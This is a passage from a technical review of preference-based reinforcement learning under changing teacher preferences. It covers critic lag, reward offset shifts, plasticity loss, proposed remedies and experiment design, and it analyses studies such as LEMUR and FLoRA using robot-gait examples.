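Networks also take far more updates than this arithmetic suggests. The target uses a slowly updated copy of the critic, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, use a common setting in which each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the critic. Suppose, generously, that the critic matches its target perfectly after every update. The error in the copy then shrinks by a factor of

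1 − 0.005 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.99995

per update, so halving it takes about 13,900 updates and reducing it to 1% takes about 92,000. With one update per environment step and a feedback session every 20,000 steps, the copy would still have 37% of the error when the next reward model arrives.

Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues (2024) added a slow copy in *Adaptive World Models* because their critics were unstable in many environments. Even with a slow copy, a network's error is not guaranteed to shrink steadily. An update that corrects the value of sprinting also changes the estimates for similar movements, and can make them more or less accurate. The program also draws batches at random from the buffer, so the critic trains little on behaviour that is rare there, such as ambling.

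### A shift in the reward's zero point

Refitting the reward model can also disturb the critic even when the teacher's preferences haven't changed. Comparisons between equally long segments don't determine the reward's zero point, so a new reward model can give every step a reward c higher than the last one did, which raises all values by c/(1 − γ). Relabelling the buffer stops this offset from favouring recent behaviour, but with γ = 0.99, an offset of 0.3 still adds 30 to the value of every action, and the critic learns that increase as slowly as any other change.

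If training continues from the existing reward model, the offset will probably drift only a little, since the loss doesn't push it in either direction. A newly initialised model starts with an arbitrary offset. Discarding the old answers and training a new network is therefore the approach most likely to cause a jump in the offset, even though it is the cleanest way to remove the old preference.

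*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited Bradley–Terry answers about segments of every length determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, including its zero point. The result depends on very flexible comparisons, such as a single transition against an empty segment, which are impossible when all clips have the same length. It also depends on the teacher making mistakes, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two segments are in total reward. A scripted teacher that never errs reveals only the order of the segments, so refitting the reward model can also stretch or shrink all the rewards. This matters in soft actor-critic, where the scale of the rewards sets how random the policy should be.

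Including clips of different lengths would fix the reward's zero point if teachers compared total reward, but a teacher who sees a one-second clip next to a two-second clip probably judges how well the robot moves. It might be better to ask whether the teacher would rather the robot carried on or stopped, since stopping has a natural value of zero.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can slow learning. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained agents to accept or reject jobs arriving at a set of servers, and added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning, a method that trains only a critic, learned at very different rates in the five versions. Centring the rewards, by subtracting an estimate of their average, made the differences disappear. The researchers' explanation is that the values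 share a large constant, and small errors in learning it can hide the differences between actions. At γ = 0.99, the learned values in the original version were around 268 without centring and 0.4 with it. The rewards were shifted from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a sudden jump.

Where episodes can end early, an offset can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a hopping robot earns 0.2 per step while it stays up, and a fall ends the episode with no further reward. Hopping forever is worth 20 and falling is worth 0. If a refit lowers every reward by 0.3, hopping is worth −10, and the best policy is to fall over immediately. Raising rewards can cause the opposite problem in a task that the agent should finish quickly. In Naik and colleagues' example, an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 1 to every reward makes all policies equally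 good, and adding more would reward the agent for staying away from the goal.

### Recoveries after a known switch of reward

The simplest way to observe the unstable period is to change a reward that the agent receives directly. Lee, Kim and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for a million steps to run forwards, then switched the reward to running backwards. This change is especially harsh because the old policy is close to the worst for the new reward.

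One experiment compared ordinary training with reward inflation, which multiplies each new reward by a slowly growing factor before storing it. At a growth rate of 2% per 100,000 steps, rewards stored after a million steps count 22% more than the first ones. With eight runs per condition, the agents trained with inflation scored higher on average during the first 200,000 steps after the change, and the two groups performed about equally after that. The area under the learning curve after the change was larger with inflation (p = 0.044).

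That is modest evidence for the method, as it comes from one task and only just passes the usual threshold. It may also have little bearing on a relabelled buffer. The method leaves stored rewards unchanged, and the description of the switch mentions no relabelling, so part of the benefit may come from giving less weight to outdated rewards for running forwards. PEBBLE would correct those rewards, which would also remove the inflation. The length of the difference is more useful for comparison. It lasted 200,000 steps, which is as long as the whole period in which the *B-Pref* walking setup, with its usual budget, queries the teacher.

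Gospodinov and colleagues changed the reward much more often. Their simulated robots had to move at a target velocity between −6 and 6 metres per second, and the target changed at random. They used an agent called Dreamer, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. Unmodified Dreamer failed whenever the objective changed, but it coped quite well with changes in physics, such as wind pushing the robot. The researchers suggest that after a change in physics, the agent still needs to reach the same states, but in a different way. A new objective can require states that the agent has rarely visited.

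A modified Dreamer, which infers the current task from its last 20 transitions and their rewards, largely solved the problem, but it broke down when the target changed every 200 steps within an episode. Gospodinov and colleagues suspect that old transitions slow this inference and propose giving them less weight. That can only be part of the reason, because a 20-transition window should contain nothing from before the change for most of each 200-step interval. A robot running at 6 metres per second also needs time to stop and turn round.

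After each of these switches, the environment gave the correct new reward from the next step, so the agents didn't have to wait for a teacher's feedback or refit a reward model. A preference-based agent would face both delays, but it could also relabel its old experience, which might shorten its recovery. The recovery times therefore can't simply serve as lower bounds for an agent that learns from comparisons.

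### When the network itself has become harder to train

The critic is slow because it starts from the wrong values, but it may also have become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025) define a network as having lost plasticity if further training can't improve its performance as effectively as it would improve that of a freshly initialised network.

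Several things may cause this instability. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that the objective in reinforcement learning changes with every round of optimisation, and each round starts from the parameters left by the last. A changepoint is a larger version of this change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links networks' reduced ability to learn partly to growing weights, which make each update relatively smaller. Raising the effective learning rate again can restore some of this ability. Other work examines dormant neurons, which output zero for nearly every input and so contribute almost nothing to learning. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, none of these explanations holds in every setting.

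Lost plasticity and wrong starting values look the same on a learning curve. To tell them apart, one could train a new critic on the relabelled buffer alongside the old one. If the new critic soon predicts returns better, either cause is still possible, because the old critic may simply have started with a larger error. Clearer evidence of lost plasticity would be an old critic that keeps improving more slowly than the new one after both have reached the same error.

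In the hardest cases, the main problem may be unstable critic updates rather than loss of plasticity. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic agents on three control tasks with noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but with the most challenging noise, instability in the critic's updates was the main cause of failure. Rewards after a changepoint are also noisy, because they come from a model fitted to a few fresh answers, but this is a different kind of noise from that in the experiment.

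### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train the critic before the robot acts again. This needs no new experience, because the relabelled buffer already has the latest rewards. By the earlier estimate, 14,000 updates would halve the error. If the target copy moved 5% of the way toward the critic at each update, the rate Gospodinov and colleagues used in some environments, about 1,400 updates would be enough, but the critic would be less stable.

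Too many updates on the same data can lower performance. Maheshwari and colleagues varied the number of updates per environment step for soft actor-critic and measured the average return after 500,000 steps. It rose from 191 with one update per step to 255 with four and 294 with eight, then dropped to 162 with 32. A single burst of updates after a changepoint is probably less risky than 32 updates at every step. But the critic can still overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the buffer, and the robot collects no new experience to correct these errors while it stands still.

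Another option is to reset the critic. In the example of the two tracks, a critic that starts from zero values the sprint at 180 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) and the amble at 360 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) after n sweeps, so it ranks the amble first from the first sweep, whereas the old critic needs 69 sweeps. But the reset also erases everything the critic had learned that was still true, such as how bad it is to stumble. If the program resets the actor too, the robot has to relearn how to move. With one update per step, Maheshwari and colleagues saw performance collapse when they periodically reset an agent's networks in full.

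Their method avoids the collapse by keeping two agents. One acts while the other, freshly reset, trains on the shared buffer, and they swap roles at fixed intervals. Over four control tasks and two update rates, the area under the learning curve was about 38% larger than for ordinary soft actor-critic and 12% larger than for plain resets. The reward stayed constant, so the acting agent was always competent at the right task, which is no longer true after a teacher's preferences change. Leaving that agent in charge prevents falls, but until the swap it keeps sprinting when the teacher no longer wants it to, and it adds only more sprinting to the buffer.

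Partial resets reinitialise only part of the network. ReDo, for example, restarts dormant neurons. When Lee, Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid, the share of dormant neurons fell from 77% to 35%, but the average return also fell, from 5,826 to 5,494. Their results on other tasks were mixed, so a lower count of dormant neurons is poor evidence that an agent will recover faster. Combining remedies doesn't necessarily help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. PoLiCER pairs a reset designed for preference-based learning with queries about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce.

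Renewed exploration can help because improving or replacing the critic will not reveal a gait that the robot never tries. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues tuned only one setting of the training algorithm, the bonus for randomness, because the algorithm might otherwise explore too little while the reward was changing. In soft actor-critic, the program could temporarily raise the temperature after a changepoint or repeat the initial exploration phase.

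Exploration can keep an agent from settling on an inferior goal. In a small experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues, an agent on a slippery grid could reach a nearby goal worth 0.25 or a distant one worth 1. With a short exploration period, 19% of 32 runs settled on the nearby goal, and none did when exploration lasted twice as long. With 50% reward inflation, which weights recent experience heavily, 94% of runs settled on the nearby goal after short exploration and 59% after long exploration. The walking robot could similarly settle on the trot, which is easy to reach from a sprint and nearly as good as the amble. But exploring makes a real robot spend thousands of steps moving badly, perhaps in front of the teacher.

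Normalising rewards addresses the jumps in offset and scale. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation keeps the scale steady. Lee, Kim and colleagues do this without subtracting the mean, to avoid changing the incentive to end an episode. On eight tasks with constant rewards, this scaling did slightly worse than leaving the rewards alone, with a combined score of 64 against 69.

In tasks without early endings, subtracting the average reward is particularly useful after a change. For the robot stuck in one transition, the entire gap of 180 comes from its average reward falling from 1.4 to −0.4. A centred critic would give that transition a value of zero before and after the change, and only the estimate of the average would have to change. But the buffer contains data from many older policies, so the average reward in the buffer isn't the current policy's average. If the estimate is off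 by 0.1, an offset of 10 remains in the values. Naik and colleagues therefore update the estimate using the critic's prediction errors.

They also suggest temporarily lowering the discount factor when the environment changes. At γ = 0.9, a reward change of 1.8 can open a gap of at most 18, and exact updates halve it in seven sweeps. During that period, the agent would plan only about ten steps ahead instead of a hundred. None of the experiments covered here tested this after a change in preferences.

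Gradual blending makes the change itself smaller. The program keeps the old reward model and relabels the buffer with

(1 − α) × old reward + α × new reward

while α rises from 0 to 1. Because the teacher's utility is a weighted sum, this is the same as moving the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) in small steps, and it takes the best gait from the sprint through the trot to the amble. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, provide the closest evidence. They trained networks on sequences of image and text tasks, and plasticity loss was much less severe when one task turned gradually into the next. Their explanation is that a small change moves the best parameters only slightly, so training can follow them, whereas an abrupt change can leave the network in a poor solution. These were supervised tasks with known answers, without a critic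 that learns from its own estimates.

Blending delays learning of the teacher's new preference. If α rises steadily over 100,000 updates and the slow copy behaves as calculated above, the critic's error relative to the blended reward never exceeds about 36, compared with 180 after an abrupt change. But its error relative to what the teacher now wants is still 167 after 20,000 updates, compared with 66 without blending. Blending is therefore worthwhile only if the smaller jumps prevent a collapse. A reward model fitted to old and new answers together already blends the two preferences, so adding a further delay makes little sense in that case.

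Conservative value estimates guard against the loop in which the agent pursues whatever the new reward model overrates. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains an additional critic whose targets use only actions found in the replay buffer, and pulls the policy towards the actions this critic favours. On a simulated running task with 100 queries, STAR overestimated the true return by 7%, compared with 32% and 25% for two rival methods. Removing this pull lowered the score on that task from 714 to 580, and the success rate at opening a window from 65% to 41%.

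The teacher never changed in these experiments. When a teacher does change, this remedy discourages the agent from exploring again. If the buffer is full of sprinting, the best-supported actions are those of a sprinter. A conservative agent is less likely to collapse after a changepoint but more likely to keep doing what it did before. The remedy seems best suited to a robot whose buffer still contains its early, varied behaviour.

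### Measuring the unstable period

All scores should use the teacher's true utility under the new weights. The learned reward is unsuitable because its zero point and errors change with every refit, and scores under the old weights fall as the agent adapts to the new ones. A curve that switches from the old weights to the new ones at the change makes a full recovery look like a permanent loss, because the robot's sprint earns 4.2 per step before the change and a perfect amble earns 3.6 after it. The agent's score should instead be compared with that of an agent trained on the new weights from the beginning.

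The depth of the dip is the difference between that reference and the lowest score after the change. Its two parts are worth reporting separately. When the teacher changes, the value of the sprint drops to 1.8 before any training takes place, which is 1.8 below the reference. No algorithm could avoid this shortfall. If the robot then starts to stumble and earns 1.0, the further drop of 0.8 comes from the training.

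Time to recover is the number of environment steps until the score comes within a chosen margin of the reference and stays there for several evaluations. Area lost is the total shortfall over a fixed number of steps after the change. The table compares two imaginary runs over 100,000 steps, with a reference of 3.6 per step.

| After the change, the robot … | Lowest score | Time to come within 5% | Time to come within 15% | Area lost |
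|---|---|---|---|---|
| stumbles for 20,000 steps, then ambles | 1.0 | 20,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 52,000 |
| sprints for 20,000 steps, then trots | 1.8 | never | 20,000 steps | 68,000 |

The first run has the deeper dip and the smaller loss. With a margin of 15%, the two recover equally fast, but the second never finds the best gait. Which run is better depends on how much harm a stumble does. A stumble does almost no harm in simulation but may break a real robot.

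Runs are likely to differ more after a change than before it, because recovery depends partly on whether a robot happens to try the right gait. Averaging over runs can hide these differences. If half the runs recover after 20,000 steps and the other half after 80,000, the mean curve shows a 60,000-step plateau at partial recovery that no single run went through. Experiments should therefore report each run's recovery time and count the runs that never recover, since leaving those out would make the least reliable method look fast.

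## Experiments that change the teacher's trade-off during training

The most direct test of the whole loop of new queries, refitting and relabelling is a short appendix experiment in the first version of *LEMUR*, from July 2026. Adikari and colleagues changed a teacher's weights partway through training, and the agent's returns kept rising. It is unclear whether this means the loop is enough to follow a change, because the description omits details needed to interpret the result and the task may have required little adaptation.

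### How LEMUR learns from several teachers

LEMUR is meant for teachers who disagree. It trains a separate reward model for each teacher, using only that teacher's answers. It then trains six soft actor-critic policies, each with its own weights for the teachers. For example, one policy might give Teacher A 80% of the weight, and another only 20%. A search procedure adjusts these weights during training, and afterwards each teacher can choose the policy that suits them best.

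The six policies share a replay buffer that stores one reward per teacher for each transition. The program queries all the teachers at every feedback session, and otherwise follows Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE loop. The changed-teacher test used MO-Cheetah, a two-objective version of the simulated two-legged runner.

| Setting | Value on MO-Cheetah |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Forward speed and control cost (a penalty for effort) |
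| Teacher A's weights | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Teacher B's weights | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Exploration before the first query | 100,000 steps |
| Queries per teacher per session | 300 pairs of 50-step segments |
| Total queries per teacher | 3,900, which implies 13 sessions |
| Reward model training | 100 passes through the answers at first, then 30 after each later session |
| Runs | Five random seeds |

With constant teachers, giving each policy its own buffer hurt performance most, while removing relabelling had little effect. One likely reason for the small effect is that LEMUR needs few answers on this task. Over the whole run, 260 answers per teacher were enough for adequate policies, and the first session alone provides 300. The rewards in the buffer are therefore usable after the first fit, and later relabelling only refines them. This would no longer be true after a real change of preference.

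### A change at step 200,000

In the test, Teacher A's weights changed at step 200,000. Mean returns over five seeds kept rising, and the spread between runs widened just after the change. Adikari and colleagues attribute the wider spread to refitting the reward model.

A companion test added a third teacher at step 400,000. This is easier in one respect, because the new teacher's reward model starts with no old answers that new ones could contradict. The program can label all the old transitions with the new teacher's reward, and the other two teachers' rewards stay valid. Even a perfect result would show only that the loop can add a preference late, not how well it replaces one.

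The paper doesn't give the changed teacher's new weights or the size of the change. It doesn't specify whether Teacher A's score after step 200,000 used the old weights or the new ones, and it has no control run without new queries or without relabelling. The description mentions three objectives, although MO-Cheetah has two.

The missing size matters a great deal on this task, because speed dominates both teachers' utilities. Another of Adikari and colleagues' experiments makes this visible. They averaged the parameters of two trained policies in various proportions and measured the results by both teachers' weights. The policy a fifth of the way from Teacher A's to Teacher B's earned 2,332 by Teacher A's weights and 1,485 by Teacher B's. If f is its total reward for speed and c its total (negative) reward for effort, then

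0.6f + 0.4c = 2,332

0.4f + 0.6c = 1,485

which gives f ≈ 4,026 and c ≈ −209. The reward for speed is about 19 times the penalty for effort. A teacher would prefer this run to standing still as long as speed had more than about 5% of the weight. So although the paper describes Teacher B as preferring slow, economical gaits, Teacher B's weights favour running fast as well. If Teacher A's weights had moved all the way to Teacher B's, the best policy would probably have changed very little, and an agent that ignored the change would have kept improving by both standards. (This also makes it doubtful that disagreement alone explains why agents trained on pooled answers barely improved on MO-Cheetah.)

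By the same numbers, if Teacher A's weights moved from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) and the score switched with them, the return of an unchanged runner would immediately fall by 36%. A move to (0.8, 0.2) would raise it by 36%. A mean curve that keeps rising is consistent with a small change, a change towards speed, or a score that still used the old weights. The agent may also have adapted quickly, but we can't tell from the curve alone.

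The timing of the change adds to the problem. The companion test runs past step 400,000, so if both runs had the same length, the change came in the first half, when returns were rising anyway. A policy that is still learning to run can improve a lot with further training under almost any weights on speed and effort.

Each of the six policies trains on a mixture of the two teachers' rewards, so before the change its effective weight on speed is between 0.4 and 0.6. If Teacher A's new weight was in that range, one of the policies may already have suited it. Switching to another policy is a good way to serve a teacher who changes, but it doesn't test relabelling.

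### Did the learner already know the new weights?

LEMUR's reward models predict each objective separately, so a program given the new weights can use them to relabel the replay buffer at step 200,000 without asking the teacher any questions. Old answers also remain valid because the program stores each one with its weights.

In the revised version, from October 2026, the scripted teacher answers each query under exactly the weights that the program draws for it. If the program kept drawing weights around the old ones, the teacher's answers wouldn't change, so they can reflect a new trade-off only if somebody gives the program the new weights. If the first version worked in the same way, the learner knew about the change before the teacher had answered anything.

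The reweighted predictions would probably have been decent after a moderate change. Lowering the speed weight from 0.6 to 0.4 moves it only a little over two standard deviations of the query weights, and about 1% of the earlier queries would already have had a speed weight that low.

The wider spread doesn't settle the question, because one bad run out of five is enough to produce it. If all five runs earn 2,000 and one then drops to 1,000, the standard deviation rises from zero to 447, while the mean falls only to 1,800. Refitting could cause such a drop, but so could a critic that learns slowly, and there is no constant-teacher run at the same step for comparison.

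The logging method could even have hidden a dip in returns. In the revised version, Adikari and colleagues report the best return among the last nine training episodes for each teacher. If returns are roughly normal, the best of nine is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean fell from 2,000 to 1,900 while the standard deviation between episodes doubled from 100 to 200, the logged return would rise from about 2,150 to about 2,200. They may have logged returns differently in the first version, but any test of a change should report the average return as well as the best.

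### What the revised version tests instead

The revised version defines each teacher's weights as fixed and no longer includes a teacher that changes or a third teacher that joins late. One experiment uses three or four teachers, but all of them are present from the start. Adikari and colleagues still criticise hand-specified ways of combining preferences as brittle when preferences shift during deployment, but no experiment now tests LEMUR under such a shift. They don't explain the omission, and it isn't evidence that the earlier result was wrong.

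Two of the new experiments would be useful for a better test. One replaced each teacher's reward model with three ordinary networks that predict a single reward and never receive the teacher's weights. The agent still learned compromise policies, though its returns were somewhat lower and varied more between runs. With this version, a scripted teacher could change its answers, and the program would receive no other information about the change.

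In the other experiment, two of the researchers acted as teachers. One was to prefer fast running and the other calm, low-effort motion. Each answered 200 queries in eight sessions of 25, which took under half an hour in total, and the agent trained for 60,000 steps after each session. Agents trained on only one teacher's answers moved very differently: the fast-running teacher's agent took long, bounding strides, while the other teacher's agent adopted a low crouch and covered less ground. The two researchers evidently disagreed more than the scripted teachers do. But the evidence is a set of images, the researchers knew the method, and neither of them changed their preference.

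### Teaching a robot a second preference

*FLoRA* reports the closest other experiment. The researchers trained a reward model on answers about one task and then gave it 20 to 400 answers about a new preference, such as closing a drawer from the right-hand side. They trained the policies with PEBBLE, so training included relabelling. Scripted teachers answered the queries and made mistakes about 10% of the time.

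The comparison covers three ways to refit the reward model. The first trains the whole old network only on the new answers. The second, co-training, uses the old answers as well. The third trains only the low-rank correction described earlier. For the larger number of answers on each task, the table shows the average return over five seeds, first by the old reward and then by the new one.

| Task | New answers | New answers only: old, new | Co-training: old, new | Low-rank correction: old, new |
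|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 3,412, −10.7 | 3,663, −3.0 | 4,622, −3.9 |
| Pressing a button | 400 | 1,290, −7.4 | 1,638, −11.9 | 1,825, −4.4 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 400 | 727, −4.9 | 1,392, −6.1 | 1,645, −13.4 |
| Two-legged walker | 100 | 333, 864 | 622, 916 | 686, 917 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 319, −45 | 386, −25 | 450, −41 |
| Four-legged robot | 100 | 118, 844 | 131, 867 | 191, 870 |

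Training on the new answers alone gave the lowest old-reward return of these three methods in 11 of 12 conditions, counting the runs with fewer answers. Co-training also did better than training on the new answers alone on the new preference in eight of the 12 conditions. Many of these differences are small relative to the variation between seeds, so the safer conclusion is that forgetting the old reward did not consistently help the agent adapt to the new preference.

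The drawer task suggests why. After 200 answers about the preferred side, the reward model trained only on new answers gave high rewards in a narrow region. A robot following this model could avoid the drawer's left side but fail to close it, for instance by pushing the table. The old answers contained information about closing drawers, which the teacher still wanted the robot to do.

On a four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side, training on new answers alone succeeded in 10% of 20 episodes, compared with 65% for the low-rank correction. SURF, which adds artificially labelled and altered clips to the training data, succeeded in 75% of episodes, but the robot came close to a collision in 40%, compared with 10% under the low-rank correction.

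Some of these results would mean the opposite for a teacher whose trade-off has reversed. The researchers wanted the robot to keep the old reward while learning the new one, and their main comparison adds the two returns. On the drawer task, the old reward makes up almost all of that sum. Measured on the new preference alone, the low-rank correction beat co-training in only five of 12 conditions.

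The learner was also given the time of the preference change and told which answers reflected the new preference. The experiment is therefore better evidence about refitting than about detecting a change or coping with one during training. It does give a reason to be careful about discarding old answers, even when the program has the exact changepoint.

### Other experiments leave out part of the loop

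*COPR* (2023) trains a language model on a sequence of preference datasets and mixes in 1% of the earlier data to prevent forgetting. As in the robot experiment, success includes keeping the old preferences. By contrast, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on teaching robots, studies rewards that change with what has happened in the environment, according to a rule with learnable parameters. For example, a teacher may want the robot to slow down after a near miss. Once the robot has learned the rule, it can use it to predict the teacher's later answers, whereas an unexpected change makes some earlier answers misleading.

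Bui and Huynh let the weights drift on the same two-legged runner, but their agent receives the true reward for each objective and a noisy reading of the current weights, and never asks for a comparison.

In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a student's preference for direct or interactive teaching switches during a lesson, and the assistant chooses its style from the student's replies. Across 500 openings in both directions, the assistant fitted the preferences better than a permanently direct style in 61% of comparisons and better than a permanently interactive style in 68%. It won 43% of comparisons against an oracle that knew about the switch one turn earlier. The assistant adapted without further training, so there was no reward model to refit or buffer to relabel. The oracle comparison is still worth copying, because it measures how much the delay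 in detecting the switch hurts the fit.

### An experiment that would settle the question

*RIME* (2024) uses the usual scripted teachers to test a method for learning from unreliable answers. These teachers need only a small modification to simulate changing preferences, which is to use one set of weights before a given training step and another afterwards. The learner should not be told either set of weights or when the switch happens.

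The change in trade-off has to make the old behaviour bad. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, calls shifts in reward or preference the cleanest test of adaptation, because behaviour that was optimal before the shift can become misleading. On MO-Cheetah, the experimenter could multiply the effort penalty by 20. The run calculated above would then be worth about 2,400 to a teacher with weights (0.8, 0.2) and about −2,500 to one with weights (0.2, 0.8). The experimenter would need to train agents on the true rewards to check that the best policy under the new weights is a slow gait, not standing still.

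The teacher's trade-off should change after the scores have levelled off, while plenty of queries remain. At that step, the program can save the complete state of each run and continue it in several versions. The versions of a run share the same history, so differences between them don't come from one having learned to walk better before the change. Apart from the changes listed here, every version would match the full loop.

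| Version after the changepoint | What the comparison with the full loop shows |
|---|---|
| The teacher stays constant | How the scores would have developed anyway |
| The teacher gives no new answers | Whether the agent needs them |
| Old transitions keep their old rewards | The effect of relabelling |
| The program discards all old answers | The effect of stale answers |
| A new critic trains on the relabelled buffer | The effect of the old value estimates |
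| The learner receives the new weights | What it costs to learn them from answers |
| A new agent starts from scratch | Whether following the change beats starting again |

The version without new answers checks the experiment itself. Liang and colleagues' proof for a simpler setting shows why a learner can't follow a hidden change without some form of feedback. If this version recovers as well as the full loop, either the learner learned the new weights another way or the change didn't require new behaviour.

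The agent that starts from scratch should get the same number of new answers and environment steps as the others get after the change. Otherwise, an older agent could do better merely because it had more data. If an older agent recovers more slowly than the one trained from scratch, its earlier training has not sped up its recovery, although on a real robot it may still cause less damage while it recovers. The version that discards old answers would need the true changepoint, so it measures the best case. It could be compared with a discount of the kind Son and colleagues use, which works without detecting the change.

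Five runs per version would be too few. If recovery times in two independent groups differ by one standard deviation, five runs per group detect the difference less than 30% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires 17 per group. Eight versions with 17 runs each would make 136 runs. Adikari and colleagues report training times of three to five hours, so this would take roughly 400 to 700 hours on a single GPU, which most research groups can afford. Comparing versions that share a history should reduce the number of runs needed. The runs should be scored on the measures of recovery already described.

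The next experiment would need human participants. It could follow the format of LEMUR's human test, with eight sessions of 25 queries, but the participants should not be the researchers. After the fourth session, half of them would read that the robot's battery is low and that it now has to save energy. The other half would reread their original instructions. This second group is necessary because Ji and Chen found that people's feedback on similar behaviour can vary widely while the agent trains. Repeating a few pairs in every session would show how much of the difference is due to mistakes.

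People's true utility is unknown, so it can't be used to score the agents. New judges given the energy-saving instructions could compare clips of the adapted agent with clips of the one trained from scratch, without knowing which is which.

An instruction on a card produces a clear change on a known date, but when people change their own minds, the change may be partial and they may not notice it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that models trained on a static snapshot of a person's preferences may fail to predict that person's later decisions. To test whether the loop can follow such changes, the researchers would have to bring the same people back over weeks while the agent keeps training, and repeat some of the old questions each time.

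## Policies that take the trade-off as an input

When a teacher's trade-off changes, an agent that collects new answers, refits its reward model and relabels its replay buffer has to learn new behaviour. The main alternative is to learn in advance how to act under many trade-offs, so that the agent only has to choose new weights after a change. The robot would already be able to sprint, trot and amble before anyone wanted it to save energy.

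### Why a few policies can serve every trade-off

Write V(π) for the list of a policy's expected returns, one per objective. The teacher's utility at each step is a weighted sum of the objectives, and it makes no difference whether we apply the weights at each step or to the totals at the end. So

value of policy π under weights w = w · V(π)

The list V(π) doesn't depend on the weights, so once a program has estimated it, the program can value the policy for a different teacher with one multiplication per objective. The table shows three policies that each keep to one gait forever, using the earlier scores per step and γ = 0.99.

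| Policy | Return for speed | Return for energy saving | Value at (0.8, 0.2) | Value at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 500 | 100 | 420 | 180 |
| Trot | 400 | 300 | 380 | 320 |
| Amble | 200 | 400 | 240 | 360 |

When the teacher moves from the old weights to the new ones, the program compares the new weighted sums, 180, 320 and 360, and switches to the amble at once. The sprint's separate returns of 500 and 100 are still correct. An ordinary critic has stored only their weighted sum under the old weights, 420, and may need thousands of updates to correct it.

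If we plot each policy's value against the weight on speed, we get three straight lines, and the highest line at each weight gives the best achievable value. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this best value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. A small number of policies can therefore cover infinitely many weights. A set that contains a best policy for every choice of weights is called a convex coverage set.

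Convexity also limits how much value the program loses when it lacks a policy. Suppose it has learned only the sprint and the amble, which are each worth 300 at equal weights. The best value at those weights can't exceed the average of 420 and 360, which is 390, so the program loses at most 90. It loses 50 in this case, because the missing trot is worth 350.

All this depends on the utility being linear. A jog with returns of 440 for speed and 190 for energy saving would be faster than the trot and save more energy than the sprint, but under any weights at least one of those two gaits would have higher utility. A teacher who wants the fastest gait that scores at least 150 on energy saving would choose the jog, but a coverage set built for linear weights can leave it out.

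### From stored policies to one network

In *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005) save the current policy and its list of returns whenever the preference weights change. They then pick the stored policy with the highest value under the new weights and continue training from there. They tested this method on network routing and on a version of Buridan's ass, a problem in which an animal can't decide between two piles of food. The method helps most when preferences recur. For example, a robot that has only learned to sprint must start from that policy the first time its teacher wants to save energy, but it can return to sprinting immediately if the teacher changes back.

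A more recent version learns several policies in parallel. Vaishnav, Donta and Magnusson (2025), in *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning*, keep a separate table of action values for each of several preferences and interpolate between them for preferences the agent hasn't met. (LEMUR's six policies are also a small set of this kind.)

Abels and colleagues replaced the set with a single network that receives the weights as an input. The network predicts a return for each objective for every action, and the agent takes the action whose returns are worth most under the current weights. To keep the network from forgetting earlier trade-offs, they train it on each sampled transition under both the current weights and earlier weights chosen at random. They also add a second buffer that keeps whole episodes whose returns are spread as widely as possible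 across the objectives, so an episode of ambling can stay available for training after a long period of sprinting.

They compared this conditioned network with a set of stored networks and with one network retrained on only the current weights. Every learner received the new weights immediately and could apply them to the objective values in its buffer, so the retrained network resembles the relabelling loop with instant and perfect rewards. The table shows the average regret per episode, which is the utility lost relative to the best policy, over the last 250,000 steps of the mining task.

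| Learner | Abrupt changes | Abrupt, with diverse buffer | Gradual changes | Gradual, with diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Stored networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

With abrupt changes and the diverse buffer, the conditioned network lost about two thirds less utility than the retrained one. Over the whole run, including the time spent learning the trade-offs, its advantage was 37%. The stored networks did equally well by the end but failed under gradual changes. None of them had enough time to learn accurate values, so the program kept older policies that it overestimated and discarded newer ones. The retrained network settled on one policy for all weights.

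Giving the network the trade-off weights as an input doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. When Abels and colleagues trained the conditioned network only on the current weights, with abrupt changes and an ordinary buffer, its regret over the whole run was 0.347, slightly worse than the retrained network's 0.324. The diverse buffer also helped the retrained network after abrupt changes, so a program that relabels could benefit from keeping a diverse buffer.

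### Sharing what the network learns between trade-offs

A conditioned network learns slowly if it has to discover good behaviour separately for each set of weights. Suppose that, from the next state, it still predicts a sprint for weights (0.2, 0.8), with returns (500, 100), but already predicts a trot for equal weights, with returns (400, 300). An ordinary update for (0.2, 0.8) uses the sprint's value of 180, although the trot would be worth 320 under the same weights.

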